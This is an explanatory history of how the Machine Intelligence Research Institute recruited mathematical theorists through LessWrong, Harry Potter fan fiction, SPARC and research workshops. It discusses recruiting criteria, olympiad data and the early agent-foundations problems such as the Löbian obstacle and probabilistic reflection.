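# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruited theorists through rationalist channels

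## MIRI, the rationalist community and the theory it wanted to staff

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the danger from artificial intelligence more capable than people. It now mostly campaigns. Its stated purpose is to help prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone knows how to make such systems safe. For much of the 2010s, it was a research group whose staff used logic and probability to work out what would make a very capable reasoning machine trustworthy. They thought they would have to create this field themselves, so they needed to recruit people to work in it. MIRI found most of them through a blog, a Harry Potter fan fiction, and the workshops, summer programs and retreats that grew up around the readers of both.

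Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, founded MIRI in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. The founders' original aim was nearly the opposite of MIRI's present one. Malo Bourgon recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what is now called the alignment problem: how to build smarter-than-human AI with goals that fit human ones. Yudkowsky's term was "Friendly AI".

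Yudkowsky worked alone at the institute for its first four years. It moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and by 2006 most of its effort went into reaching the public. Its most prominent project was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on AI and other future technologies that drew about 1,000 people by 2011. Bourgon says that from about 2006 to 2012 the institute tried to build communities concerned with threats to humanity's survival and with good reasoning in general. The rationalist community was the main result.

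### The change of direction in 2013

Within a few months MIRI handed over most of its outreach to other organisations. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the new Center for Applied Rationality took over MIRI's classes in reasoning. MIRI adopted its new name on 30 January 2013, partly because Singularity University wanted to avoid confusion between the two. It chose a bland name also because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013).

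That April, MIRI (2013) said it would instead focus its research on mathematics and spend less on outreach, since institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up the same cause and had more prestige. Its earlier research had included forecasts of how AI might develop and philosophical work on human values, but MIRI thought good work of those kinds was hard to get because so few people knew enough to contribute. In its view, more people could contribute to mathematics, since anyone with the right training could quickly understand a clearly stated problem and might enjoy working on it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI.

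MIRI's evidence for this was a draft result on its blog. Within hours, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it. That is decent evidence that outsiders could understand the problem, but much weaker evidence about recruitment, because taking a job at an obscure nonprofit could require a mathematician to give up far more than commenting on a blog does.

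MIRI was tiny when it made this turn. According to its *2013 in Review*, it had five full-time staff at the end of that year, and Yudkowsky was the only researcher among them. Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute with Louie Helm as his deputy, and Malo Bourgon and Alex Vermeer looked after its programs.

Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record of a meeting with a prospective funder, shows roughly how MIRI divided its work. Muehlhauser, Helm and Bourgon ran the administration and organised workshops, while Yudkowsky's next job was to describe open problems as quickly as he could, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. MIRI defended its four-to-one ratio of administrators to theorists by saying that good administrators were easier to find than people who could do the theory, so it should protect the theorists' time. One hire would have doubled the research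 staff. With so few staff, a single friendship or well-timed blog post could change the make-up of the whole team, and any statistics about whom MIRI hired are sensitive to the same chance events.

The mathematical period did not last. In 2017 MIRI added a line of research that relied heavily on engineering, and in December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. The theory team lasted until 2024. That August, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

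### The blog, the fan fiction and the workshop organisation

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the principal writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how to think more accurately despite habits such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky published a new post there on most days. In February 2009, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he used those posts to seed LessWrong, a community blog on software like Reddit's. By August 2011 the site had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month and local groups meeting in over two dozen places, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011). Activity sank in 2015 and 2016, and some users declared the site dead. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, a team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017, rebuilt it and brought the readers back.

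The Sequences are the essays Yudkowsky wrote in those first years on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. He finished them in April 2009, and they later came out as a book. They remained the community's core reading. Newcomers who worked through them learned Yudkowsky's way of talking about probability, and his case that advanced AI is dangerous, before they met anybody from MIRI. MIRI classed the Sequences as public outreach, alongside the Summit.

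LessWrong's ties to MIRI were formal as well as personal. In its review of 2013, MIRI referred to LessWrong as its own website. According to *The LessWrong Team*, some years after the relaunch MIRI owned the lesswrong.com domain, and the people who ran the site were legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality but made their own decisions.

"Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality" (HPMOR) is Yudkowsky's retelling of the Harry Potter story around rationalist themes. He published it online in instalments from 28 February 2010 to 14 March 2015. Fanlore, an encyclopedia of fan works, gives its length as 122 chapters and 660,000 words. MIRI was connected to the book through Yudkowsky, who was a full-time research fellow there. He signed the story "Less Wrong", so readers could see the blog's name on the title page.

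The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches techniques for forming accurate beliefs and acting well on them. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012, according to *Center for Applied Rationality*, a page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. CFAR grew directly out of MIRI, which had run a "Rationality Minicamp" and a "Rationality Boot Camp" in 2011 and wanted another organisation to take over that work. MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) refers to CFAR as a "sister organization". Salamon had earlier worked on MIRI's own recruiting, and wrote the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* in December 2009 (SIAI was MIRI's former abbreviation).

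### What the theorists were to work on

MIRI called its mathematics "Friendly AI theory" until about 2014 and "agent foundations" after that. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. The standard theories of rational choice and probability describe an idealised agent that stands outside the world it reasons about and has unlimited computing power. A real AI would be a program running on a computer inside that world, with limited time to think. It might be able to read and rewrite its own code, and other people might have copies. Most of the problems MIRI studied arise from these differences.

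One group of problems concerns agents that reason about themselves. Suppose a program with safe goals can write a more capable successor. It cannot check in advance every decision the successor will make, because that would take the capability it lacks. It needs a general argument that whatever the successor proves to be safe is in fact safe. If both programs use the same formal logic, a theorem of the logician Martin Löb blocks the obvious version of that argument, because a consistent logical system of ordinary strength cannot prove, as a blanket statement, that everything it proves is true. The first program could still approve a successor that used a weaker logic, but then the logic would have to get weaker with each generation. MIRI called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

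A second group concerns uncertainty about mathematical facts, or "logical uncertainty". Probability theory handles ignorance about dice and weather well, but not ignorance about arithmetic, because its usual rules give a probability of one to anything that follows logically from what an agent knows. For example, a sensible person would give even odds that a digit of pi nobody has computed is odd. The ideal reasoner in standard theory already knows the answer, and the theory doesn't cover reasoners who don't. The same difficulty arises constantly with programs, since a program's output is also a mathematical fact that may take a long time to find out. MIRI wanted a theory of what probabilities are reasonable in such cases and how they should change as a reasoner does more computing.

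Another problem is how an agent should make decisions in a world that contains predictors or copies of it. The classic example is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor sets out an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Yet players who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, while those who take only the closed box nearly always leave with $1,000,000. This is a thought experiment for humans but close to an everyday situation for software, because anyone who has a program's code can predict its choice by running it.

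Copies raise a similar difficulty. Suppose two players must separately choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, and each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. If the players are copies of one program in the same position, they will choose alike, so they can only both cooperate or both betray. A decision rule that overlooks this leads both to betray, though both would do better by cooperating. MIRI wanted a rule under which an agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that may be running in more than one place.

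In 2013, MIRI classed all of these as "math problems", as distinct from "philosophy problems", which were too confused for anyone to state. One example of a philosophy problem was how to extrapolate human values. MIRI hoped to turn the philosophy into mathematics bit by bit, as Claude Shannon had done for information in 1948. Even on the math problems, much of the work was finding the right definition before there was anything to prove. Someone who is very good at proving hard theorems from other people's definitions may or may not have a talent for this.

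The academic fields nearest to MIRI's research are mathematical logic, theoretical computer science, probability, and decision theory as philosophers and economists practise it. For every open problem Yudkowsky had described, MIRI could point to earlier related work by academics, such as the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's 2003 and 2005 papers on decision theory and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's papers on self-improving programs. MIRI did not think this literature had solved its problems, but it concluded that researchers could state many of them without mentioning Friendly AI, and some without mentioning AI at all.

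### Theorists, and the question about them

The theorists discussed here are the MIRI research fellows and research associates who did mathematical work on problems of this kind. Fellows were paid staff, while associates had access to MIRI's internal discussions but drew no salary. The institute might pay for associates' travel to a conference, according to a LessWrong discussion headed *The Singularity Institute is expanding its research program*, but it did not fund them to work full time.

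Engineers, writers and operations staff fall outside the group, and MIRI recruited them differently. In early 2014 it invited grants managers, science writers and executive assistants to apply directly, but told aspiring mathematical researchers to apply to a workshop first.

This report classes people as theorists by the work they did at MIRI, whatever they had done before. Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google and became a theorist. Katja Grace is listed among the research staff on MIRI's *Our Team* page, but she is not a theorist because she studied social and historical questions about AI. Yudkowsky is a theorist by any standard, but his case doesn't show how the recruiting channels worked, because he built the first of them.

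Whom did these channels select, and would an academic search have selected others? MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, considered such a search. In its 2011 plan, it proposed to visit universities, cultivate professors and look for talent at mathematical olympiads. It also described the rationality community there as "a critical source of funding and talent".

MIRI's later experience offers arguments both for and against recruiting from a blog's readership. If the problems are ordinary mathematics under another name, as MIRI's search of the literature suggests, then logic departments were full of candidates, and MIRI passed over most of them by recruiting through a blog. But by the end of 2013 MIRI had also come to believe that motivation mattered a great deal. It thought that people who approached the problems as pure mathematics could work all day on something that looked relevant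 but was of no use, and that the most novel progress had come from those who had Friendly AI in mind throughout. If that is right, recruiting from a blog whose readers already cared about AI risk helped MIRI select for motivation, which it could not have done from a list of publications.

I would not put much weight on that second observation by itself, because in 2013 very few people outside MIRI's circle had tried the problems.

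It is also unclear whether academics would have come. The researchers MIRI most wanted to work with often complained that its problems were not formal enough or took too much effort to understand. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* reported in 2015 that reviewers had more than once rejected its papers because, although the results were interesting, the AI motivation was too strange. MIRI still wanted outsiders, and its goals that year included recruiting "highly qualified specialists from outside the existential risk community".

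## 2006 to 2012: Recruiting readers of LessWrong and Harry Potter fan fiction

Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences partly to find people who could work with him. After the 2011 strategic plan came out, Carl Shulman, then on MIRI's staff, explained on LessWrong that Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and a planned book about rationality had taken up much of Yudkowsky's time for several years, in part because he hoped to recruit a larger team for Friendly AI. Most of the essays have little to do with mathematical logic, but readers who finished hundreds of them and still wanted to argue about decision theory had shown a good deal of patience and interest before MIRI spent any money on them.

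Yudkowsky took this slow route because he thought that no job advertisement could describe the people he needed, and that LessWrong was about as close to one as he could get. When a commenter asked why MIRI drew on an amateur forum and not on Google, Intel or DARPA (the US military's research agency), he answered that those places were not nearly high-end enough. He wanted winners of mathematics and programming olympiads, other young stars, and some older, experienced ones. Nobody yet had the professional skills he needed, so he looked for talented people who learned fast.

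In 2011 Wei Dai, a cryptographer and one of the forum's main contributors on decision theory, pointed out that years of blogging had apparently not brought MIRI a single full-time Friendly AI researcher. Shulman did not dispute this, but he had noticed a growing number of talented mathematicians and computer scientists taking an interest. Some had started PhDs in AI, but MIRI had no core team or research program for them to join, so the blog may have worked better than the lack of hires suggests. Shulman was fairly confident that, with plenty of money, MIRI could assemble a competent team from people he already knew. He was less sure about a world-class team, and noted that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 people who had won or would later win a Nobel Prize.

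### The visiting fellows and the decision theory list

The visiting fellows program let readers work at MIRI even when it had no job openings. In her 2009 call, Salamon invited LessWrong readers to work on MIRI's projects alongside the staff for a while. This let MIRI see how somebody worked before offering anything permanent, while the visitor found out whether MIRI was a good place to work.

Decision theory produced a more specialised group. MIRI held a workshop on the subject in March 2010, and the discussion continued on a mailing list. The subject suits a forum unusually well because a newcomer can understand Newcomb's problem in five minutes, proposed solutions are short, and a good counterexample convinces nearly everyone who reads it. Wei Dai thought the public discussions on LessWrong had made significant progress and, perhaps more importantly, had created a pool of people strongly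 interested in the topic. Some of them became MIRI's research associates.

Of the early channels, this one came closest to selecting people by their research. Candidates had already worked on the problems in writing, where others could check their reasoning, and they needed neither a degree nor a contest medal. But one associate recalled many years later that they had joined hoping to do decision theory mathematics, and found less of the kind they liked going on inside. The associate also recalled getting so many emails about saving the world that, on top of a job at Google, they became overwhelming. The associate left the program later that year. This is one person's memory, but it fits Shulman's admission that MIRI had no research program ready for the people it attracted.

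### The recruiting plan of June 2012

In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser described MIRI's recruiting strategy in two LessWrong posts. Both belonged to a series on how donors could "purchase" a reduction in AI risk, so he gave prices where he had them.

In the earlier post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, Muehlhauser (2012) explained why MIRI wanted young people. He thought they were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, had not yet settled into careers and "status games", and were better at inventing new mathematics because the mind declines with age. He called HPMOR "one of the best tools we have" for reaching them, since a surprisingly large proportion of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it, though he gave no figure. A student with no interest in AI risk will not open a paper about it, but might read a very long Harry Potter story for fun and then look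 up the author's other writing.

MIRI planned to print the first few chapters cheaply in Taiwan and distribute them to leading departments. It also wanted to send bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of academic essays from Oxford University Press. With more money, Muehlhauser would have sponsored events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. He would also have built a network of mathematically able people to talk one-to-one with promising students, so that each student always had someone to talk to next. He wanted a written list of open problems, which did not yet exist, so that people who did not care about AI risk would at least see something interesting to work on.

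The age argument met some resistance in the comments. One reader asked whether MIRI would turn away Edward Witten, the mathematical physicist, who was then 60. Muehlhauser said of course not. Another commenter cited a 1988 review in which the psychologist Dean Simonton reported that mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later falls to less than a quarter of the maximum, while the average quality of each contribution stays about the same. The same commenter then recalled once citing other studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive. The claim about mathematical ability is therefore fairly weak. Openness to an unusual career is a better reason to recruit young people, since they rarely have tenured jobs to give up.

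In mid-2012, a 20-year-old second-year mathematics student who already believed in AI risk responded to the post by asking how to find out whether a research career was realistic. The reply gave an email address for Louie Helm and a reading list. MIRI had little else to offer a willing student at the time.

### SPARC

The post's most concrete item was SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, for high school students with exceptional mathematical ability. Muehlhauser put its cost at roughly $30,000. SPARC would have no classes on threats to humanity's survival, but he expected it to draw talented students towards effective altruism in general.

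SPARC's first session ran from 6 to 13 August 2012. A commenter listed seven established summer programs for the same sort of student and pointed out that SPARC overlapped with the last days of three of them. Another doubted that MIRI needed a camp, since programs such as Ross and PROMYS already had excellent teachers, long experience and much better funding. This commenter suggested that MIRI let them teach the mathematics and approach some of their students a few years later. The reply from MIRI's side was that those camps did not teach what SPARC taught, and "they don't put these young students into contact with us". MIRI was therefore paying to meet the students as much as to teach them. The organisers wrote directly to students they wanted, relying heavily on contest results to choose them.

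Andrew Critch, one of CFAR's founders, described SPARC's purpose more broadly in *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) Fundraising*. He thought that mathematically gifted young people often never learn to apply their analytical skills to their own lives or to the world's problems. The camp taught mathematics, cognitive science, economics and programming, and participants frequently discussed personal, professional and altruistic decisions. Critch reported that alumni had formed or joined groups at Harvard and MIT concerned with effective altruism and the future of humanity.

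He was asking for money, so he had a strong reason to select good news, and student groups are not a research staff. SPARC was also a slow way to recruit researchers. A 16-year-old at the first camp would normally have finished a bachelor's degree in about 2018 and a doctorate several years later, not long before MIRI closed its theory team.

### Six criteria and five steps

On 6 June 2012 Muehlhauser (2012), in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, described the people MIRI was looking for. He called them "superhero mathematicians" and named six requirements:

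- Very high intelligence and particular skill in mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because the team would have to create a lot of new mathematics.
- Trustworthiness, because most of the work would concern AI designs that could do harm if they reached people who cared less about safety.
- Altruism, since the fate of humanity might be in the team's hands.
- Hard work and determination, since the problem was very difficult.
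- Deep commitment to reducing AI risk, so that a hedge fund or Google could not lure someone away along with dangerous knowledge.
- Unusual rationality, to avoid philosophical confusion and to help the group work well together.

A mathematics department would care about the first of these and about hard work, but little about the rest. Trust and commitment mattered largely because Muehlhauser had in mind a team that might one day design an AI itself and keep the details secret. In open research on logic or decision theory, a colleague who left for Google after three years would be a loss but not a danger.

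Muehlhauser thought the number of people on Earth who already met all six requirements "may be very close to 0", above all because so few were committed to reducing AI risk. MIRI would therefore have to create some. Mathematical ability seemed to him even harder to change than the other qualities, so the plan began with it:

1. Find people with the required mathematical ability.
2. Train them in AI risk and rationality.
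3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. From those, choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined, perhaps with some training in these qualities too.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best few.

Such a list of requirements rules out candidates quickly. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) counted 2,272 medallists among the people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. Muehlhauser specified medal-winning *level*, which includes equally able people who never won a medal. If there are about eight of them for every medallist, the starting pool is roughly 20,000 people. The multiplier of eight and all the shares in this table are invented for illustration.

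| Requirement | Share who meet it (invented) | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics at medal-winning level | starting pool | 20,000 |
| Trustworthy enough | 1 in 2 | 10,000 |
| Altruistic enough | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| Hard-working and determined enough | 1 in 4 | 250 |
| Unusually rational | 1 in 10 | 25 |
| Already committed to reducing AI risk | 1 in 100 | 0.25 |

On these numbers, MIRI could expect a team of 0.25 people. If training could bring one in five of the 25 to full commitment, the expected team would be five, but only if MIRI could find and train all 20,000. If it reached only a tenth of them, the expected team would be 0.5 people. This is why a free novel that spreads without anyone's help is attractive, as is a contest that gathers hundreds of the right people in one place.

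The table also treats the requirements as independent, which they surely are not. If everyone committed to reducing AI risk were also unusually rational, the last line would be 2.5 people instead of 0.25. LessWrong readers plausibly had both traits more often than chance would predict, but MIRI was not an impartial judge of their rationality, because it had taught them its own idea of rationality.

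Lowering the mathematical bar would help just as much, since in the example a starting pool ten times as large gives a final number ten times as large. A commenter who described himself as a young mathematician recommended this. He wrote that building a new theory takes a few people with many creative ideas and a larger number who can understand and flesh out those ideas. It might be much easier, he suggested, to accept more ordinary mathematicians who met the other requirements.

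### Objections to the plan

Many commenters asked why MIRI cared so much about the IMO. One had won a medal in an international science olympiad and thought, looking back, that the questions had been quite easy. Two of that commenter's former teammates were now studying medicine for the money. Others said that contest success depended on tutoring and on having parents or teachers who spotted the talent early. One commenter knew two IMO medallists from university who had both been through early mathematics programs and had a parent who was a mathematics professor. Another replied that many top scorers train alone or with local groups, which websites had made easier.

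Muehlhauser asked whether anyone knew a better predictor of raw mathematical ability than the IMO, the Putnam (a very hard contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada) or a perfect score on the mathematics SAT at an early age. One person answered, "Past achievement in original math research, of course." A defender of contests, in which everyone gets the same questions, pointed out that young people seldom have any such achievements. People on graduate admissions committees had told him that most student research is bad, and that when it is good, an adviser has often chosen the problem and guided the student through it.

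Both sides had a point, because they were discussing different candidates. A record of research is clearly better evidence for judging a 30-year-old, but it is no use for judging a 17-year-old, and the two sides really disagreed about whether MIRI should be looking at 17-year-olds. The critic who favoured research also said that such recruits would need another five to ten years of study before they could do anything. The reply was that MIRI could spend those years getting them interested in rationality and existential risk. That is reasonable for an institute with decades to spare, but MIRI's whole case was that it might not have that long.

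Paul Christiano, a research associate with an IMO silver medal, gave the most careful defence of using contests. He thought they produced far fewer false positives than almost any other outside sign available before a research career begins. But he added that most people at that level have no medal and some medallists are not at that level. He called himself a very marginal medallist who would have missed out if things had gone slightly differently. He said SPARC's organisers also used contests because the instructors understood the community around them and had some credibility there.

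Employers competed less for olympiad medallists than one might expect. An IMO silver medallist wrote that hardly anyone had been in touch in the year since winning. A gold medallist had not had one phone call or email about the medal in 20 years. A silver medallist in the equivalent programming contest, however, had heard from finance firms and technology start-ups throughout university. If these three are typical, MIRI had found a group that employers neglected, at least in mathematics.

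Wei Dai objected to the planned team, which, as he understood it, would have one philosophically minded person of Yudkowsky's type and otherwise consist of mathematicians. He asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. If MIRI did not expect to find a second such person, he thought that was reason enough not to build the team. He also doubted that MIRI should look for people who were certain about altruism or AI risk, because a very rational person would be unsure of both and ready to change course. He would have preferred people who strongly suspect that every idea has a flaw. Muehlhauser thanked him and promised a follow-up post addressing these points.

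This was the most damaging criticism, because contests do not test the skill at finding definitions that MIRI's problems required. A commenter on the earlier post had asked whether raw mathematical talent was really the best predictor of the ability to make a vague problem precise. Muehlhauser said he was not sure, but that the emphasis on raw talent was meant more for a later stage, when a small team would work under Yudkowsky's guidance. Yudkowsky did not think he should manage such a team, and MIRI also lacked the "Oppenheimer" it needed to manage one.

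Another commenter imagined how this would sound to a donor. The donor would hear that the institute could not find researchers it trusted, so it was training high school students recruited with the help of its project leader's Harry Potter fan fiction, and that the results were secret.

Luke Muehlhauser appealed on LessWrong for top mathematicians and contest winners to get in touch, and asked them what MIRI would need to recruit young people like them. They mostly said they wanted to see earlier technical results and "one or two cool people already on the team". Most did not care about peer review. Muehlhauser warned that people are often wrong about their own motives, and said he was also collecting other kinds of evidence.

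Critics at LessWrong had earlier told Yudkowsky that unpublished research does not count, and that good technical papers would attract one-in-a-million talents better than a book on rationality could. He had answered that he did not want the people doing Friendly AI research to waste time on academic appearances. If the contest winners' answers were accurate, Yudkowsky was right that he did not need journals, but he did need the visible results his critics had asked for, of which MIRI had few in 2012.

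### Do olympiad scores predict research?

Neither side in the 2012 argument had much data. Eight years later, Agarwal and Gaule supplied some by looking up all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000 in databases of mathematics doctorates, publications and citations. Each IMO participant tries six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42. The average in their sample was 16.

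About 22% of the participants went on to get a PhD in mathematics, around a third of them at one of the top ten departments. Higher scorers did better on every measure. When Agarwal and Gaule compared people from the same country and the same year, each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a mathematics PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easy ones. This is strong evidence that contest results are related to later success in research, because scores predicted it even among people who were all good enough for a national team.

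Agarwal and Gaule also compared medallists who had mathematics doctorates with other mathematics PhDs. The medallists published more and had more citations than the others, even those from the top ten departments. An IMO gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a PhD graduate of a top ten department. Only about 0.2% of the participants, nine or ten people, won one, so the exact ratio could easily have been very different. Still, a gap that large would be hard to attribute to luck.

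A high score might itself help a career, for example by giving a student confidence or a place at a better university. Agarwal and Gaule discuss in an appendix whether medals have an effect of their own. The answer hardly matters to a recruiter like MIRI, which needed to know who would be good at mathematics later. A score that predicts this is useful whether it reflects inborn talent, tutoring or the opportunities that a medal brings, so the complaint about tutoring is much weaker.

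The study leaves other parts of the dispute unresolved, since it does not compare contest scores with early research as predictors and it measures success by publications, citations and prizes in established mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule point out that research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses, whereas every IMO problem is known to have a solution that a student can find in a few hours. They add that people can become successful mathematicians without doing well at such contests. A LessWrong post, *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, collected similar cautions from leading mathematicians. In one, Timothy Gowers says that every year or two Cambridge gets an undergraduate who solves in minutes what takes the teachers hours, but that these students are not always the most successful researchers.

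One result in the study supports MIRI's choice of where to recruit, for a reason nobody mentioned in 2012. Participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than participants from rich countries with the same score, and were 16 percentage points less likely to take a mathematics PhD. The study's figures suggest that even among gold medallists, only about four in ten took one. So an employer who recruits through university departments will miss many very able people who could be found through contest results. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang later concluded that olympiads, especially the IMO, can be powerful tools for identifying future innovators in science and technology early.

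A medal is therefore good evidence that someone meets the first of Muehlhauser's six requirements, but no evidence that they meet the other five. MIRI had to judge those from the reading, the camp and the trial period.

### Mihály Bárász and the quantum physics essays

Mihály Bárász, an IMO gold medallist, is the best-known example of someone drawn to MIRI by this reading. According to Yudkowsky, Bárász came to LessWrong through HPMOR but became seriously interested in working for MIRI only after he read the long series on quantum physics in the Sequences. In that series, Yudkowsky argues that the many-worlds interpretation is plainly correct and uses the subject as an extended lesson in reasoning. He told Bárász's story in 2013, during a dispute about what newcomers to LessWrong should read. One regular had been steering newcomers away from the series, and Yudkowsky asked the regular to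 stop, saying this was bad advice for technical readers.

The regular refused and accused Yudkowsky of selection bias, asking how many IMO gold medallists had given up on MIRI because its founder, who was not a physicist, had chosen one untestable interpretation from several and declared it the truth. Nobody knew, because those people would have closed the page without writing in.

The complaint is correct but incomplete. Bárász's case shows that someone could go from fan fiction to physics essays to MIRI, but only a count of everyone who read the essays could show whether they attracted more strong candidates than they repelled. Yudkowsky could fairly have replied that MIRI wanted only a handful of people and did not need a good average, so an essay that put off 50 mathematicians and won over one might still be worth keeping, provided that the 50 would not have joined anyway. Even then,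 the people put off by Yudkowsky's confidence about physics may be the very sceptics Wei Dai wanted on the team, and losing them would leave MIRI with colleagues inclined to agree with the founder.

### How many people credit LessWrong

The fullest evidence on influence comes from a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. It asked 217 people what had led them to work on, or take an interest in, problems that affect the very long-term future. The survey included an open question about the most important factors in their lives and asked them to rate 34 organisations, writings and discussion forums.

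LessWrong was in the second of two tiers of leading influences in Open Philanthropy's survey, scoring near the top on some measures and much lower on others. But Open Philanthropy had asked respondents to consider the forum separately from Yudkowsky's own writing, and he was one of a few individuals whose writing had mattered more to them than some entire organisations had. CFAR was also in the second tier, partly because of programs it ran with MIRI.

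On the open question, organisations received roughly 40% of the credit for identifiable influences, personal contact with particular people 30%, books and blogs about 15%, and forums and local groups about 10%. Writing may deserve more than its 15%, because people tend to remember a conversation better than the essay that led them to it. But the figures suggest that few people went straight from a text to a career, so Muehlhauser's idea of a "next person to talk to" looks sound.

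The survey also mildly supports the critic of the quantum physics essays. Respondents, who had stayed in the field, reacted more negatively on average to organisations and writings connected with the rationalist community than to the others, even where their overall effect was strong.

Open Philanthropy's survey results do not measure how MIRI found its theorists. The organization chose respondents whose careers it thought especially valuable, and many of them had nothing to do with mathematics. Few surveys could settle the question, because MIRI hired so few theorists that a list of names would be more informative than a percentage.

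### HPMOR for Russian olympiad winners

The idea of giving HPMOR to olympiad winners was eventually tried on a large scale in Russia, without MIRI. Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, ran a crowdfunding campaign to print the book in Russian, which he describes as the most successful in the country's history. It paid for 21,000 three-volume hardcover copies, about 11,000 of which went to its backers. In December 2022 Samin and his colleagues began offering the rest to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computer science, physics, biology and chemistry. Students had to ask for a copy, and many also requested a non-fiction book about AI or existential risk. Each delivery cost around $5.

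By 2025 about 1,500 current and former students had received the book, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and its computing equivalent. Samin's *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* describes how little follow-up there was. He had everyone's contact details but no time to use them, and the other Russian speakers he knew in the effective altruism movement were busy. Someone had emailed those still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a program for talented teenagers, and a couple of them became fellows. Samin asked for a Russian speaker who understood AI risk to go through the list of medallists and offer them calls.

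One commenter thought that picking out "high-value targets" was a cult tactic. Samin did not see why. He wanted capable people to learn about what he thought was probably the most important problem humanity had faced, and to work on it if they judged it worthwhile. IMO medallists who joined the discussion elsewhere disagreed with each other. One saw no value in reaching olympiad winners or in giving the book as a gift, while another had come into AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier and found the plan extremely reasonable. Samin had the impression that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had got there because of HPMOR. This was an anecdote, and he was not a neutral observer, but it suggests that the book could bring in technical people well beyond MIRI's own circle.

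Samin (May 2026) reported in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR?* that over half of the recipients who rated the books gave them ten out of ten. That is impressive for such a long gift, although all the recipients had asked for the books and some had already read them. The ratings also do not show whether readers took any interest in AI safety. In Muehlhauser's terms, the project had carried out the first step of the 2012 plan on a scale that MIRI never managed, but it had not begun most of the other steps. Samin still had 5,500 copies left and was still asking for ideas about what to do with them and with the people who had read the rest.

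## 2012 to 2014: Research workshops as a test for hiring

MIRI had held a decision theory workshop in 2010, but the series it later used for recruiting began as an experiment with four people. From 11 to 18 November 2012, Yudkowsky worked in Berkeley with Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at UC Berkeley, and two Google engineers, Marcello Herreshoff and the IMO gold medallist Mihály Bárász. Shulman had admitted a year earlier that MIRI had no research program for the people it attracted, and spending a week on one problem was a way to start one with few resources.

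Their result concerns a limit that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1936. A consistent formal system that can express arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true, because anyone with such a definition could write a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is false". Christiano's idea was that such a system might still be able to describe the probabilities it assigns to its sentences.

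Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) illustrates the difficulty with the statement "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A reasoner who knew its own probabilities exactly could not consistently assign it any probability. If it chose a probability below 30%, it would know the statement was true and have to move to 100%. If it chose 30% or more, it would know the statement was false and have to move to 0%, which would make the statement true again.

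Christiano's scheme gives up the exactness. For any statement φ and any numbers a and b, it requires that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

P(φ) is the probability that the system assigns to φ, and 'φ' is the system's own name for that statement. Under this rule, the system is certain that P(φ) lies in any range that really contains it, however narrow, but never knows the exact value. It assigns the statement above a probability of almost exactly 30%. It is certain that this figure is over 29.99% and under 30.001%, but unsure which side of 30% it is on, so no contradiction arises.

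The four participants wrote up this result as a paper. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. Timothy Gowers commented on this draft. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. No one had yet shown that the scheme overcame the Löbian obstacle, the problem that had motivated the work.

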